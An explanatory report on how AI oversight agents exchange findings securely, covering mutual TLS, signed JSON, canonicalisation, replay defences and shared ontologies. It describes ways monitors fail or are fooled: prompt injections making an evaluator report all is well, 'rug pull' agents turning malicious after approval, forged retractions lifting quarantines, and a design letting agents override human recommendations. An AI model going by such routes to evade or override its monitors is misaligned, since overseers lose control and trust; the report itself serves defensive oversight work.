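# Communication protocols between AI oversight agents: mutual TLS, standard data formats and shared ontologies

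## What are oversight agents, and what do they need to tell each other?

An oversight agent is an AI system that evaluates, audits or restrains another AI system. "Agent" here means a program, usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly plans a step, acts using its tools and observes the outcome. Some oversight agents check another system's messages for leaks or attacks. Others probe a new model for hidden goals, or can suspend a system that misbehaves. When several agents watch the same system, one often has to act on what another has found, so they need a communication protocol, which is a set of agreed rules for how messages are sent, how they are formatted and what their terms mean.

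Suppose a company uses an AI model for customer support. A privacy evaluator reads the conversations, and an intervention agent can block a reply, suspend the model or call in a person. The evaluator tells the intervention agent that the support model disclosed a customer's medical detail, rates the risk at 0.8, gives its reasons and includes a pointer to the transcript. This kind of message, called a finding, contains an evaluation, usually with a risk score (a number or grade for how likely or how severe a harm is), a justification and pointers to evidence. The intervention agent has not read the conversation, so it relies on the finding to decide what to do.

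### Why AI systems check other AI systems

One reason to automate oversight is volume. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an analysis for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list among their risk factors agents that act faster and at greater scale than human reviewers can scrutinise. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, similarly wrote in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) that it automated its audits because human audits take time and are hard to validate.

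A separate checker also has different incentives from the system it watches. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) compares overseer agents with market surveillance teams. The overseers observe interactions, learn to detect suspicious patterns and trigger interventions such as rate limits or escalation to a human, and they have no stake in the reward that the other agents pursue. If a support model is rewarded for closing tickets, for example, the privacy evaluator doesn't share that reward and so has one less reason to overlook a leak, though it may still fail to detect one.

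*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) argues against having every agent police itself, because this would be costly and give uneven protection, and because each agent sees only its own part of a conversation and so cannot detect collusion among the others. In the paper's design, sentinel agents detect threats, including privacy leaks, and a coordinator agent decides what to do, for example whether to quarantine the offender. The privacy evaluator and the intervention agent divide the work in the same way, so in both designs the agent that detects a problem has to send a message to the agent that responds to it.

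Evidence is mixed on whether more checkers give better oversight. Anthropic set an investigator agent to find the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour. According to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*, the agent succeeded 10–13% of the time, and 42% of the time when a "super-agent" pooled the findings of several investigations. This large gain came from pooling repeated investigations, and the experiment did not test combining different kinds of checker.

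Gosmar and Dahl tested different kinds of checkers together in the November 2026 version of their paper, using 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks. One language model, Gemma 4 12B, caught 419 of the 500 attacks and raised 57 false alarms. They then added four fixed text patterns and a check on sender behaviour, and counted a message as flagged if any component flagged it. This caught no more attacks and increased the false alarms to 84. For a more cautious model, Qwen3 8B, the same additions increased the attacks caught from 217 to 276 and the false alarms from 11 to 58. The extra checkers helped when they detected attacks that the main one missed. Checkers that share a base model are less likely to do this, because they tend to miss the same attacks.

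### What passes between them

A risk score alone gives the receiver little to act on. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a fuller exchange, in which an enforcement layer queries a "safety oracle" about each action an AI system proposes. The reply can include a safety score, the oracle's uncertainty about that score, a separate measure of how poorly past audits cover this kind of case, the thresholds that apply, and the oracle's version.

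A clinical example from Malomgré and Simoens shows why the extra fields matter. A patient reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a medicine, and a hospital assistant drafts a reply. Past audits have barely covered this type of advice, so the audit-coverage uncertainty exceeds its threshold. The enforcement layer therefore withholds the reply and queues the case for verification, whatever the safety score is. The score alone would not have given it grounds to do so. In their design, each derived record also lists the records it came from, so an auditor can trace why a block occurred. Work queues hold references to evidence instead of full copies, like the pointer to the transcript in the privacy evaluator's finding.

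Findings also lead to further messages. The intervention agent may request more evidence, and the privacy evaluator may have to withdraw what it sent. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of exchange for sentinel agents. A sentinel marks an agent as "under-review" and gives a short reason code and a confidence, which is 0.92 in the paper's example. The coordinator compares this report with alerts from other sentinels, may query the suspect agent directly, and then either quarantines it or returns it to "normal".

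The return to normal works as a retraction, and it needs a rule about authority so that a suspect agent cannot clear itself. Under ASP, a human operator, or a coordinator acting for one, outranks a sentinel, and a sentinel outranks the agent it watches, so an agent's report about itself cannot lift a quarantine. The alert never contains the offending content. The same restriction would suit a finding about a medical detail, because quoting the detail would leak it again.

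### Three separate questions

When the finding arrives, the intervention agent needs to know who sent it and whether anyone has altered it, which depends on the channel; whether it can parse the finding, which depends on the format; and whether it and the sender mean the same thing by it, which depends on the ontology. Each of these calls for different tools.

The channel relies on cryptography. In public-key cryptography, each party has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out freely. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a standard function computes from any piece of data. Changing one character of the transcript gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second transcript with the same hash. To make a digital signature, the sender computes the message's hash and combines it with the private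 key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that message.

A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuing authority, that a public key belongs to a named party. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard protocol for encrypting internet connections, uses certificates to prove the server's identity. In mutual TLS (mTLS), both ends prove their identity this way.

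The format of a message determines whether a program can extract specific information from it. JSON and XML are two common formats that store data in labelled fields, so a program can look up the risk score and read 0.8. A schema is a machine-checkable description of which fields a message has and what type of value each can hold. Reid and colleagues give an invented example from travel booking. One agent passes on an employee's request in plain prose, accurately but without the departure airport. The booking agent guesses, and books a flight from the wrong city. If the request had been a form with an empty field for the airport, the booking agent would have stopped and asked. Reid and colleagues also cite a study that traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents. That figure may not apply to oversight agents, because the agents in the study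 were cooperating on a task, while a system under review may have reason to confuse the agents overseeing it.

A correctly formatted finding can still be ambiguous. The 0.8 might be the probability that a disclosure took place, or a grade for how bad it was. "Disclosed" might or might not cover repeating a patient's own diagnosis back to that patient. A taxonomy, which is a list or tree of categories such as kinds of harm, would at least give both agents the same label for the event. An ontology goes further by formally defining concepts and the relations between them, so that a program can draw inferences. It could define disclosure to a third party as a relation between a discloser, a piece of information, the person it concerns and a recipient other than that person. A program could then infer that repeating the diagnosis to the patient does not qualify, because the patient is the person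 it concerns.

An agent can format its output correctly and still get the meaning wrong, as Gosmar and Dahl's experiment shows. Two language models had to return a JSON object with a risk score between 0 and 1 for each of five kinds of attack, and both produced valid output for all 1,000 messages. The same cut-offs applied to both models, 0.70 for prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into a model's input) and 0.50 for everything else. With these cut-offs, Gemma caught 84% of the attacks and Qwen caught 43%.

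Gosmar and Dahl then rescaled the cut-offs for each model using half of the messages and tested the result on the other half. Qwen's F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were right, rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Gemma's rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. Qwen had already been distinguishing many of the attacks, but its scores for them fell below the shared cut-offs.

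The category labels were also unreliable. Gemma flagged 44 of the 50 identity attacks, in which a sender poses as someone else, but put only 8 of the 50 in the identity category. A coordinator that revokes credentials after an identity attack and quarantines the sender after a prompt injection would often have taken the wrong step in response to a valid message. The test used synthetic messages and two small models that did not send findings to each other, and fixed cut-offs stood in for a receiving agent. Still, a receiver that applied one threshold to scores from both models would have had the same problem.

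Securing the channel is also separate from agreeing on what messages mean. An mTLS connection would have delivered Qwen's low numbers intact and proved who sent them, but it would not have made them easier to interpret. Without authentication, two agents with a perfect shared vocabulary could not tell a real retraction from a forged one. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues separate the layers similarly. They point out that existing monitoring software could already carry their status reports but lacks agreed meanings for words such as "degraded". Developers can adopt their vocabulary without using their messages or transport.

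### A proposal that joins the three layers

The Federation of Ethical Agents, a design by Jon Kurishita, specifies something for each layer. According to a profile on the forum LessWrong, Kurishita is a retired cybersecurity engineer who now does freelance AI safety research. The design is self-published, and *Welcome to Kurishita's AI Alignment Series* (2025) labels it an "Independent AI Research Publication". The Federation is part of a larger scheme, the Dynamic Policy Layer, which sits between users and a large AI model, checks the model's outputs against a set of rules called the Ethical Baseline, and intervenes when they deviate. A component called the Ethical Reasoning Validator makes the judgements in real time. The Federation supervises that validator, maintains the rules and decides on serious interventions.

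The Federation chapter of Kurishita's *DPL* divides the work among several types of agent. Ethical evaluation agents judge the model's outputs, each specialising in one value such as fairness, honesty or privacy. Audit agents check the evaluators' logs, including justifications and dissenting opinions, for bias or manipulation. The auditor's role rotates so that no agent holds it for long. Security agents attack the system to find its weaknesses, research agents look for new threats in an isolated test environment, and communication agents manage the connections.

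All messages between these agents must travel over encrypted, authenticated channels, for which Kurishita suggests TLS with mutual authentication. For the content there is a menu of options:

- JSON or XML for evaluations, risk scores and supporting evidence
- controlled natural language, meaning ordinary language cut down to a fixed grammar and vocabulary, to reduce ambiguity
- formal logic for rules and reasoning, either predicate logic (statements about things, their properties and their relations) or deontic logic (statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden)
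- a shared ontology of concepts in AI ethics and security, so that all agents understand key terms alike

In the implementation chapter of Kurishita's *DPL*, each message has a type, sender and recipient identifiers, a timestamp, the data and a digital signature, and each receiver rejects malformed input.

The agents discuss and justify their preliminary assessments, then vote. Most operational decisions, such as escalating an intervention, need a supermajority of, for example, 66% or 75%. Major changes to the Ethical Baseline or to the Federation's own governance may need unanimity or close to it, while 51% may be enough for other decisions. If eight agents vote under a 75% threshold, escalating the case of the medical detail takes six votes. Those votes can all be validly signed and correctly counted while the voters hold different views of what a disclosure is, so the threshold is useful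 only if the agents share an ontology that defines the term.

On that layer the design is thinnest. Kurishita describes what a shared ontology is for but does not set out its concepts and relations. The treatment of scores shows what can go wrong without them. Each value module, the part of the validator that judges one ethical dimension, produces a number "indicating alignment" with that dimension. The example formula then combines these numbers into an overall risk score:

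R = Σ(wᵢ × sᵢ) / Σwᵢ

where sᵢ is the score from module i and wᵢ its weight. If a high module score means good alignment, the formula gives well-behaved outputs the highest risk. If it means danger, the description of the modules is wrong. The chapter does not settle which. Averaging has a further cost. Suppose five modules have equal weight, privacy scores a danger of 0.8 and the other four score 0.1. The overall risk is then 0.24, and a serious leak looks minor. Kurishita leaves the weights and the choice of formula to the Federation, so a better rule could replace this one.

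These ambiguities would matter more in the Federation than in most systems, because the design takes people out of routine control. An irreversible "DEPLOY" command ends direct human access to the core components. Human reviewers keep a strategic role. The chapter on the Federation gives them the final say in one passage, but in another it lets the agents override a human recommendation in exceptional circumstances. Kurishita acknowledges open problems, including how to make audit agents good at judging other agents' reasoning and who oversees the overseers.

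### How much of this exists

Nobody has reported building the Federation. Kurishita calls the technical chapter a "conceptual implementation" and "not a prescriptive guide". It describes planned tests on a dummy model before deployment but reports no results.

Other parts do exist. Anthropic has used auditing agents on real models. According to its post, one agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models and took part in the assessment of Claude 4. Gosmar and Dahl built a working sentinel that sends alerts to a coordinator in a travel-planning scenario, but they measured only how well it detects attacks. Malomgré and Simoens released code and two demonstrations, and write that they cannot yet show empirical evidence for all their intended uses. ASP is a version 0.1 proposal with a draft schema and illustrative implementations. It requires authentication, but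 mutual TLS is optional, and each deployment decides how to issue and revoke credentials.

Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare. The main exception was coding tools that hand sub-tasks to worker agents. None of these projects has tested communication between oversight agents that combines an authenticated channel, a standard format and a formal ontology. Most of the evidence on each layer therefore comes from fields that already depend on it, such as internet security, the scoring of software vulnerabilities and the sharing of threat intelligence.

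## What does mutual TLS prove about the agent at the other end?

When the privacy evaluator connects to the intervention agent over mutual TLS, each verifies that the other holds a particular private key, and that an authority it trusts has tied that key to a name. This doesn't show which model is using the key or how good its judgement is. The cryptography works the same way for oversight agents as for any other program, but the evidence on how people deploy TLS comes from web services and agents' tools, so it is a weaker guide to oversight agents.

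### The handshake

A TLS connection starts with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on encryption keys and prove who they are. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most of the internet's technical standards, issued the current text of TLS 1.3 in July 2026. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* requires the server to authenticate itself and lets it decide whether the client must do so too. The client is the end that opens the connection, which here is the privacy evaluator. The intervention agent is the server.

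The evaluator's opening message contains a fresh random number, the encryption methods it supports and a key share, which is the public half of a key pair it has just made for this connection. The intervention agent picks a method and replies with its own key share. Both agents use these shares to compute the same secret, usually by a method called Diffie–Hellman. The simplest version uses a publicly known prime p and base g. The evaluator picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The intervention agent picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, modulo p, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p.

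With p = 29, g = 2, a = 5 and b = 8, the shares are 3 and 24, and both ends compute 7. An eavesdropper who sees 29, 2, 3 and 24 could find 7 by trying every exponent. With numbers as large as those TLS uses, nobody knows a practical way to find the shared value on an ordinary computer.

Everything after this exchange is encrypted, but neither agent has yet verified who holds the other copy of its secret. An attacker on the network could have intercepted both key shares and substituted its own, and would then share one secret with the evaluator and another with the intervention agent.

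The intervention agent next sends a certificate request, which makes the connection mutual. If the server leaves this message out, the handshake still succeeds, but the server gets no information from TLS about who the client is.

The intervention agent then sends its certificate and a signature over the handshake so far, made with the matching private key. The certificate alone would prove nothing, since anyone can copy it. The signature covers the evaluator's random number, so an attacker cannot reuse a signature from an earlier connection. It also covers the key shares, which prevents the interception described above. The two ends would have seen different shares, so the signature would not match. A last message, called Finished, contains a checksum over the handshake that only someone with the shared secret can compute. It ties the intervention agent's identity to this connection's keys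 and confirms that nobody altered the opening messages, for example to force a weaker encryption method.

After checking all this, the evaluator sends its own certificate, signature and checksum. The intervention agent can identify the evaluator only at this point. Rescorla notes that a server may start sending data earlier, and that this data goes to an unauthenticated client. An intervention agent should therefore withhold anything sensitive, such as a list of suspended models, until the evaluator's messages have arrived.

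From here on, both ends encrypt their traffic with keys derived from the shared secret. Even an attacker who controls the whole network cannot read the finding, or change its 0.8 to 0.2 without the receiver noticing. The attacker can still see how long each message is unless the sender adds padding. That could matter between oversight agents if messages that report a finding are usually longer than those that report no problem.

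The agents use their certificate keys only for signing. The secret that protects the traffic comes from the temporary key shares, so someone who steals the evaluator's private key next year still cannot decrypt findings recorded this year. This property is called forward secrecy. When an agent reconnects, TLS lets it resume with a key saved from an earlier connection. If the two ends skip the new key exchange to save time, the new session has no forward secrecy.

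### How an agent gets its certificate

Rescorla leaves the interpretation of certificates to each application's designers. The most developed rules for interpreting programs' certificates come from work on workload identity, a cryptographic identity that an organisation issues to a running program rather than a person. The established framework is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). An IETF working group, WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), is standardising the same model. According to API Evangelist's *WIMSE*, none of the group's documents was a finished standard by August 2026.

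Under both schemes, a program's name has two parts. The trust domain identifies the organisation or environment that vouches for the program, and the path identifies the program within that domain. The privacy evaluator might have the path "privacy-evaluator" in its company's trust domain.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent obtains a certificate for such a name. When the agent starts, a provisioning component collects facts about it, such as which platform launched it and how it is configured, and checks them against local policy. If the facts pass, the component issues a short-lived certificate and renews it automatically before it expires. The component can repeat the checks at each renewal.

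Salowey and Rosomakho (2026), in *Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS*, recommend generating the private key where the program runs instead of sending it over the network, and they forbid unrelated programs from sharing a key. Kasselman and colleagues add that an AI agent's language model must have no access to the agent's credentials, because a prompt injection could trick it into disclosing them. This rule is especially important for oversight agents, since their job is to read text from systems that may be hostile.

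Short certificate lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen key. If certificates last an hour and a thief copies the evaluator's key ten minutes after issue, the thief can pose as the evaluator for at most 50 minutes, even if nobody notices. With a one-year certificate, the thief could continue until someone discovered the theft and revoked the certificate. Kasselman and colleagues therefore treat short lifetimes as an alternative to explicit revocation. Salowey and Rosomakho still require the receiver to check whether a certificate has been revoked, using published lists, live queries or some other source.

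Fifty minutes may be too long if the stolen identity can lift a quarantine. Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that cutting off a stolen identity immediately requires the receiver to look up the sender's status during the handshake. Connections that are already open need separate handling, and Kasselman and colleagues suggest that agents subscribe to security alerts and close the affected sessions when one arrives. None of this helps if a thief obtains the issuing authority's key, because the thief can then produce certificates in any agent's name for as long as receivers trust the authority.

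The intervention agent also has to check more than whether a certificate is valid, because in a company with its own issuing authority, the support model under review may well hold a valid certificate too. Salowey and Rosomakho warn that a receiver can let in unintended programs if it accepts any valid certificate without checking whether the sender is allowed to do what it requests. The intervention agent therefore needs a list of the names that may send findings about the support model, and the support model's own name should not be on it.

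It must also compare the whole name. If it checked only the path, another organisation could name one of its own programs "privacy-evaluator" and pass it off as the real one. Salowey and Rosomakho's defence is a fixed table that matches each trust domain with the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both Diffie–Hellman key exchange and the signature methods that certificates use today. Key exchange is the more urgent problem because an attacker can record encrypted findings now and decrypt them once such a computer exists, whereas a forged signature is useful only for handshakes that happen after that. Findings that reveal medical details may need to stay confidential for decades.

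Budzyn and colleagues recommend a hybrid key exchange, which combines a current method with a quantum-resistant one so that an attacker has to break both. Replacing signatures adds more overhead, because a signature under ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant standard, takes 2,420 to 4,627 bytes depending on the security level, compared with 64 bytes for ECDSA, a common current method.

Mutual TLS incurs this overhead twice because both ends send certificates. If each end sends two certificates with one signature apiece, plus its signature over the handshake, the connection needs six signatures. These take up 384 bytes with ECDSA and between 14,520 and 27,762 bytes with ML-DSA, not counting ML-DSA's larger public keys. Budzyn and colleagues expect the extra data to require more round trips, which add the most delay on slow links such as those to drones. They also note that ML-DSA signatures are faster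 to verify than ECDSA ones, so the delay comes from transmission. This delay would probably be small for oversight agents that share a data centre and keep their connections open.

### When a proxy stands between the agents

Mutual TLS authenticates whatever is at the other end of the connection, which is often a proxy. Many company networks route traffic through gateways or load balancers that end one TLS connection and start another. The intervention agent then receives the proxy's certificate instead of the evaluator's.

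Kasselman and colleagues call mutual TLS the most common way for agents to authenticate at the connection level. They consider it particularly suitable when agents need encryption, authentication and short-lived identities together, but say it cannot be relied on across intermediaries such as gateways. A gateway could add a line to each request naming the original sender, but anyone who can reach the intervention agent directly could write the same line. Salowey and Rosomakho therefore forbid receivers from trusting that line over the certificate unless some other mechanism protects it. Both documents use signatures on the messages themselves for these cases.

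The agent-authentication document is still a draft. It lists authors from companies including Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI. The WIMSE group adopted Kasselman and colleagues' text, and a successor under the group's own name replaced it in September 2026.

The group broadly favoured adoption, though not unanimously. According to minutes from the IETF meeting in July 2026, one participant opposed adoption at that stage because the draft conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent counts as a workload. Yaron Sheffer, who supported adoption, had told an IETF meeting in June that the draft felt like a "shopping list of standards". Sheffer's main concern was how the WIMSE parts fit with OAuth, a family of standards for granting a program limited access to a service. These objections are mostly about what counts as an agent and how to give it permissions. The separate mutual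 TLS draft was less contentious. The July minutes describe it as fairly stable, and Salowey and Rosomakho's October revision made only editorial changes.

### Declaring mutual TLS in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that AI agents use to find each other, delegate tasks and return results. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, describes each agent's Agent Card as a JSON file stating who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Version 1.0, from March 2026, added mutual TLS to the authentication methods a card can declare, according to the project's release notes, *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*.

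certified's *Integrate with A2A*, the documentation for a Python library, gives a worked example. The card for a computing agent defines a security scheme of type "mutualTLS", explains which authority must have signed the client's certificate, and lists the scheme as a requirement. A client without a suitable certificate fails during the handshake, before the agent's software receives any message. An intervention agent could publish the same declaration.

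A system that uses A2A would have to choose to use mutual TLS. The project's guide, *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, requires HTTPS, which is web traffic over TLS, for all production traffic and recommends that clients check the server's certificate. The server agent's card states how clients should authenticate themselves, and the documentation for `certified` lists API keys and OAuth tokens as the common alternatives to mutual TLS. Red Hat (2025) explained that client agents obtain their credentials outside the protocol, so an organisation that wants mutual TLS also needs a system such as SPIFFE to issue certificates.

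The same guide recommends TLS 1.2 or higher. In July 2026 the IETF set a stricter rule for new designs. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) cites that version's security proofs and the weaknesses it fixes. A new protocol designed specifically for oversight agents should therefore start from TLS 1.3.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which a forged agent card imitates a trusted one and changes only the address. A2A allows agents to sign their cards, but Ghumare stresses that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since it was signed. The client still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key. Mutual TLS would stop the privacy evaluator from sending a medical finding to a forged address, but only if the evaluator already knew which name to expect in the intervention agent's certificate.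 The check would be useless if the evaluator took that name from the forged card.

### Certificates and bearer tokens

The usual alternative to a client certificate is a bearer token, a string that grants access to whoever presents it. The client sends the token with each request, so if a gateway logs it, anyone who reads the log can send findings or retractions as the evaluator until the token expires. With mutual TLS, the evaluator signs the handshake with its private key but never sends the key, so there is no equivalent string to copy.

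Kasselman and colleagues are especially critical of static API keys, which they call an "antipattern" for agent identity. These keys usually last a long time, are hard to replace, and have no cryptographic link to a particular agent.

Tokens do have two advantages. They pass through proxies, and they can state permissions. According to its documentation, certified uses both methods, with a certificate to identify the caller and a token to specify what the caller may do. An agent with a valid certificate but no token can identify itself but do nothing else. In oversight, the privacy evaluator could use the same certificate for every connection, while separate tokens allowed it to report on the support model but not to lift a quarantine.

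### What people have deployed

The largest recent measurement covers servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI agents to external tools and data. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one false positive.

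Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 (30%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) used a static token or API key, the method that Kasselman and colleagues advise against. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. One was a company's internal customer database the operator had left open by mistake. It exposed more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

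Mutual TLS is not among the three categories, but the scan would probably have missed it. A server that requires a client certificate can refuse the connection before any MCP greeting gets through, so the scan would not have counted it. The scan also could not see servers on private networks, where a company would likely run its oversight agents.

OAuth did not guarantee a secure setup either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Weaknesses in dynamic client registration, which lets new client programs register themselves, affected 96.6% of the servers. The result is less general than it looks because the team chose only servers that supported such registration and dropped 316 that strict company access controls made untestable. The 119 were therefore probably less protected than average. Automatic registration is still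 risky for oversight, because a program that can register itself as a new evaluator skips the step where a provisioning component would have checked what it was.

API Evangelist scanned its catalogue of public programming interfaces in August 2026 and found thirteen providers that declared mutual TLS. It also reports that workload identity is used mostly inside private networks. These findings suggest that an organisation could use well-established tools to run mutual TLS among its own oversight agents, but would find few outside services ready to connect the same way.

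### What runs behind the key

If an operator replaced the model inside the privacy evaluator and kept the rest of the program, every handshake would still succeed. Yet Gosmar and Dahl's test suggests that switching from Gemma to Qwen with the same cut-offs would roughly halve the number of attacks the evaluator catches. Handshakes would also succeed if an attacker altered the model, or if a prompt injection in a transcript made it report that all is well. Budzyn and colleagues describe a deliberate version, the "rug pull", in which an agent behaves well until others approve it and turns malicious after an update.

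For many agents, the certificate does not name the model. Kasselman and colleagues treat the agent as the program that calls a language model, and the model as a separate party to which the agent authenticates. If the evaluator uses a model hosted by another company, the evaluator's certificate covers only the calling program, so the host could change the model without affecting the certificate.

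Attestation narrows this gap by providing signed evidence of what software or hardware is running, rather than who holds a key. Typically, protected hardware computes hashes of the software as it loads and signs them with a key that never leaves the chip. A verifier compares the hashes with approved values, and the authority issues a certificate only if they match. Kasselman and colleagues allow for this kind of check when an agent first gets its certificate and at each renewal, but do not require a particular mechanism.

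If the hashes cover the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), attestation would expose a switch from Gemma to Qwen. Someone who has tested how many leaks a particular version of the evaluator catches could also publish the results with that version's hash. A receiver that sees the same hash then has grounds to apply those results to the agent it is talking to.

A matching hash shows only that the model is the approved one, not that it is honest or competent. A prompt injection leaves the weights unchanged, so the hashes would still match while the model followed an attacker's instructions. If the model is hosted remotely, attestation of the evaluator's own machine does not cover the weights, and the host would have to supply separate evidence.

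Attestation also raises engineering problems. At the July IETF meeting, Tirumaleswar Reddy proposed adding the evidence and the verifier's result to each web request in networks where attestation over TLS stops at a proxy. One participant objected that the evidence has to be tied to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability. Without that tie, a compromised agent might pass off evidence from a healthy machine as its own. Reddy replied that a unique number binds the evidence to each request. Another participant thought combining evidence about the platform with evidence about keys would be very complex. The IETF's June 2026 document list, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, shows this proposal and several others on attestation as individual drafts that the group has not adopted.

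Even with sound attestation, mutual TLS protects only the connections that use it. For instance, two agents that can both write to a shared file can exchange messages there without a TLS handshake.

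## How can a finding be verified after it leaves the channel?

After the connection closes, the intervention agent may forward the privacy evaluator's finding to an audit agent or store it for a review months later. Mutual TLS authenticates only the two ends of one connection, so the audit agent can confirm that the message came from the intervention agent but not what the evaluator originally found. If the intervention agent had changed the 0.8 to 0.2 to justify letting a reply through, mutual TLS on the second connection would not detect the change.

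A recording of the first connection wouldn't prove who sent the finding, because both ends hold the same encryption keys. The intervention agent could itself have produced any message in the recording.

The IETF's *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), a draft, not a standard, identifies the same gap in agent protocols generally. These protocols secure each hop and authenticate the caller, but they leave no evidence that could prove what the other party asserted if that party later denied it. The draft proposes a signed message envelope that limits what the recipient may do with the contents and expires after a set time. Expiry suits a permission to suspend a model, but an auditor reviewing the suspension a year later must still be able to check the finding behind it.

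### Signing the finding itself

If the evaluator signs the finding with its private key, anyone with the public key can check it, however many agents have passed it on. The difficulty is that a signature covers exact bytes, and programs often rewrite the bytes of a JSON message without changing the data. Suppose the evaluator writes:

`{"risk": 0.80, "case": "S-1042", "event": "disclosure"}`

The intervention agent's database might store a finding and later write it out with the fields in a different order and 0.8 instead of 0.80. The data is the same, but the hash is different, so the signature no longer matches.

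One solution is canonicalisation, which means converting the data to a single agreed byte form before hashing it. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785 in 2020, set out the usual rules for JSON. A program removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names alphabetically (including those in nested objects), leaves lists in their original order, writes every number and string in one fixed way, and encodes the result as UTF-8. The finding becomes:

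`{"case":"S-1042","event":"disclosure","risk":0.8}`

The evaluator hashes and signs this form. The signature goes in an extra field, which both sides leave out of the calculation. The audit agent can then rebuild the same bytes from whatever version of the finding reaches it.

JCS requires I-JSON, a stricter version of JSON. Bray (2015) warns in *The I-JSON Message Format* that receivers may not treat integers above 9,007,199,254,740,991 as exact. Many programs would read transcript numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 as the same number, so a signature on a finding about one transcript would also be valid for the same finding about the other. Bray recommends storing such numbers as text. Accented letters are also a risk, because Unicode can represent each one either as a single character or as a letter plus an accent. JCS doesn't convert between the two forms, so a database that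 does will invalidate the signature on any finding it changes.

JSON Web Signature (JWS), a standard format for signed data, can avoid canonicalisation. The sender encodes the finding's bytes as base64url text and signs the resulting string. The receiver can verify the signature before parsing anything, but people can't read the finding in a log until they decode it. JCS keeps the finding readable, but the receiver has to parse the data before verifying it. Rundgren and colleagues therefore require the receiver to check that the message is valid I-JSON, check it against the application's own rules, and verify the signature, all before acting on it. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 of A2A combines the two methods by specifying a JWS signature over the JCS form of an agent card.

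The audit agent also has to find the right public key. An A2A card's signature identifies a key and gives a web address from which to fetch it. If a verifier trusts whatever address it receives, a forger can sign with a new key, supply an address that serves that key, and pass the check. The documentation for Bernstein, software that passes tasks between agents over A2A, warns of the same problem with cards that include their own public key. The audit agent therefore needs its own record of which keys belong to the evaluator.

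That record has to go back far enough to include expired keys. If the evaluator's certificates last an hour, the key that signed a finding will have expired long before an annual review. The reviewer needs an archived copy of the public key and evidence that the signature existed before the key expired or anyone stole it. A timestamp inside the finding isn't enough, because a thief who signs with an old key can enter any time. A dated log entry held by another party is better evidence.

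### Replayed and misdirected messages

Anyone who holds a signed message can send it again. Suppose that in March the evaluator signs a retraction that lifts a quarantine on the support model, and in June a new leak leads to a second quarantine. If the evaluator wrote only that the model may return to normal, someone could resend the retraction in June and its signature would still be valid.

A signed timestamp lets the receiver reject old messages, and a nonce, which is a random value that the sender uses only once, lets it recognise repeats. A receiver that rejects anything more than five minutes old needs to store only the last five minutes of nonces, provided the agents' clocks roughly agree. These limits apply when an agent is about to act on a message, but not when an auditor reads an old one such as the March retraction.

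Even when a signed message is valid and fresh, a verifier may accept it for a different service, task or delegation than the intended one. Okutomi (2026) calls this "context diversion" in *A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity*. For example, a genuine finding about a test copy of the support model might cause the live one to be suspended. To prevent this, the evaluator can sign the score together with the recipient, the model under review and the case number. A retraction should likewise identify the finding it withdraws, which would also have kept the March retraction from working in June.

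### When the signature is valid but the content is in dispute

Two agents can verify the same signed finding and still read different risk scores from it if it contains both `"risk": 0.9` and `"risk": 0.1`. A parser that keeps the first value returns 0.9, a serious leak, while one that keeps the last returns 0.1, a minor one. If the evaluator signed those exact bytes, the signature is valid in both cases. The intervention agent could therefore see 0.1 and take no action, while the audit agent sees 0.9 and concludes that the intervention agent ignored a serious leak.

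The ambiguity comes from the original JSON specification, which said that names within an object "SHOULD be unique". Crockford (2013), in *JSON Duplicate Keys*, complained that some developers took this to mean names could repeat, and suggested that parsers reject duplicates or else keep only the last value. A committee at the standards body OASIS noted that implementations handled duplicates in several ways. It considered a proposal to forbid senders from using them but leave the receiver's response undefined.

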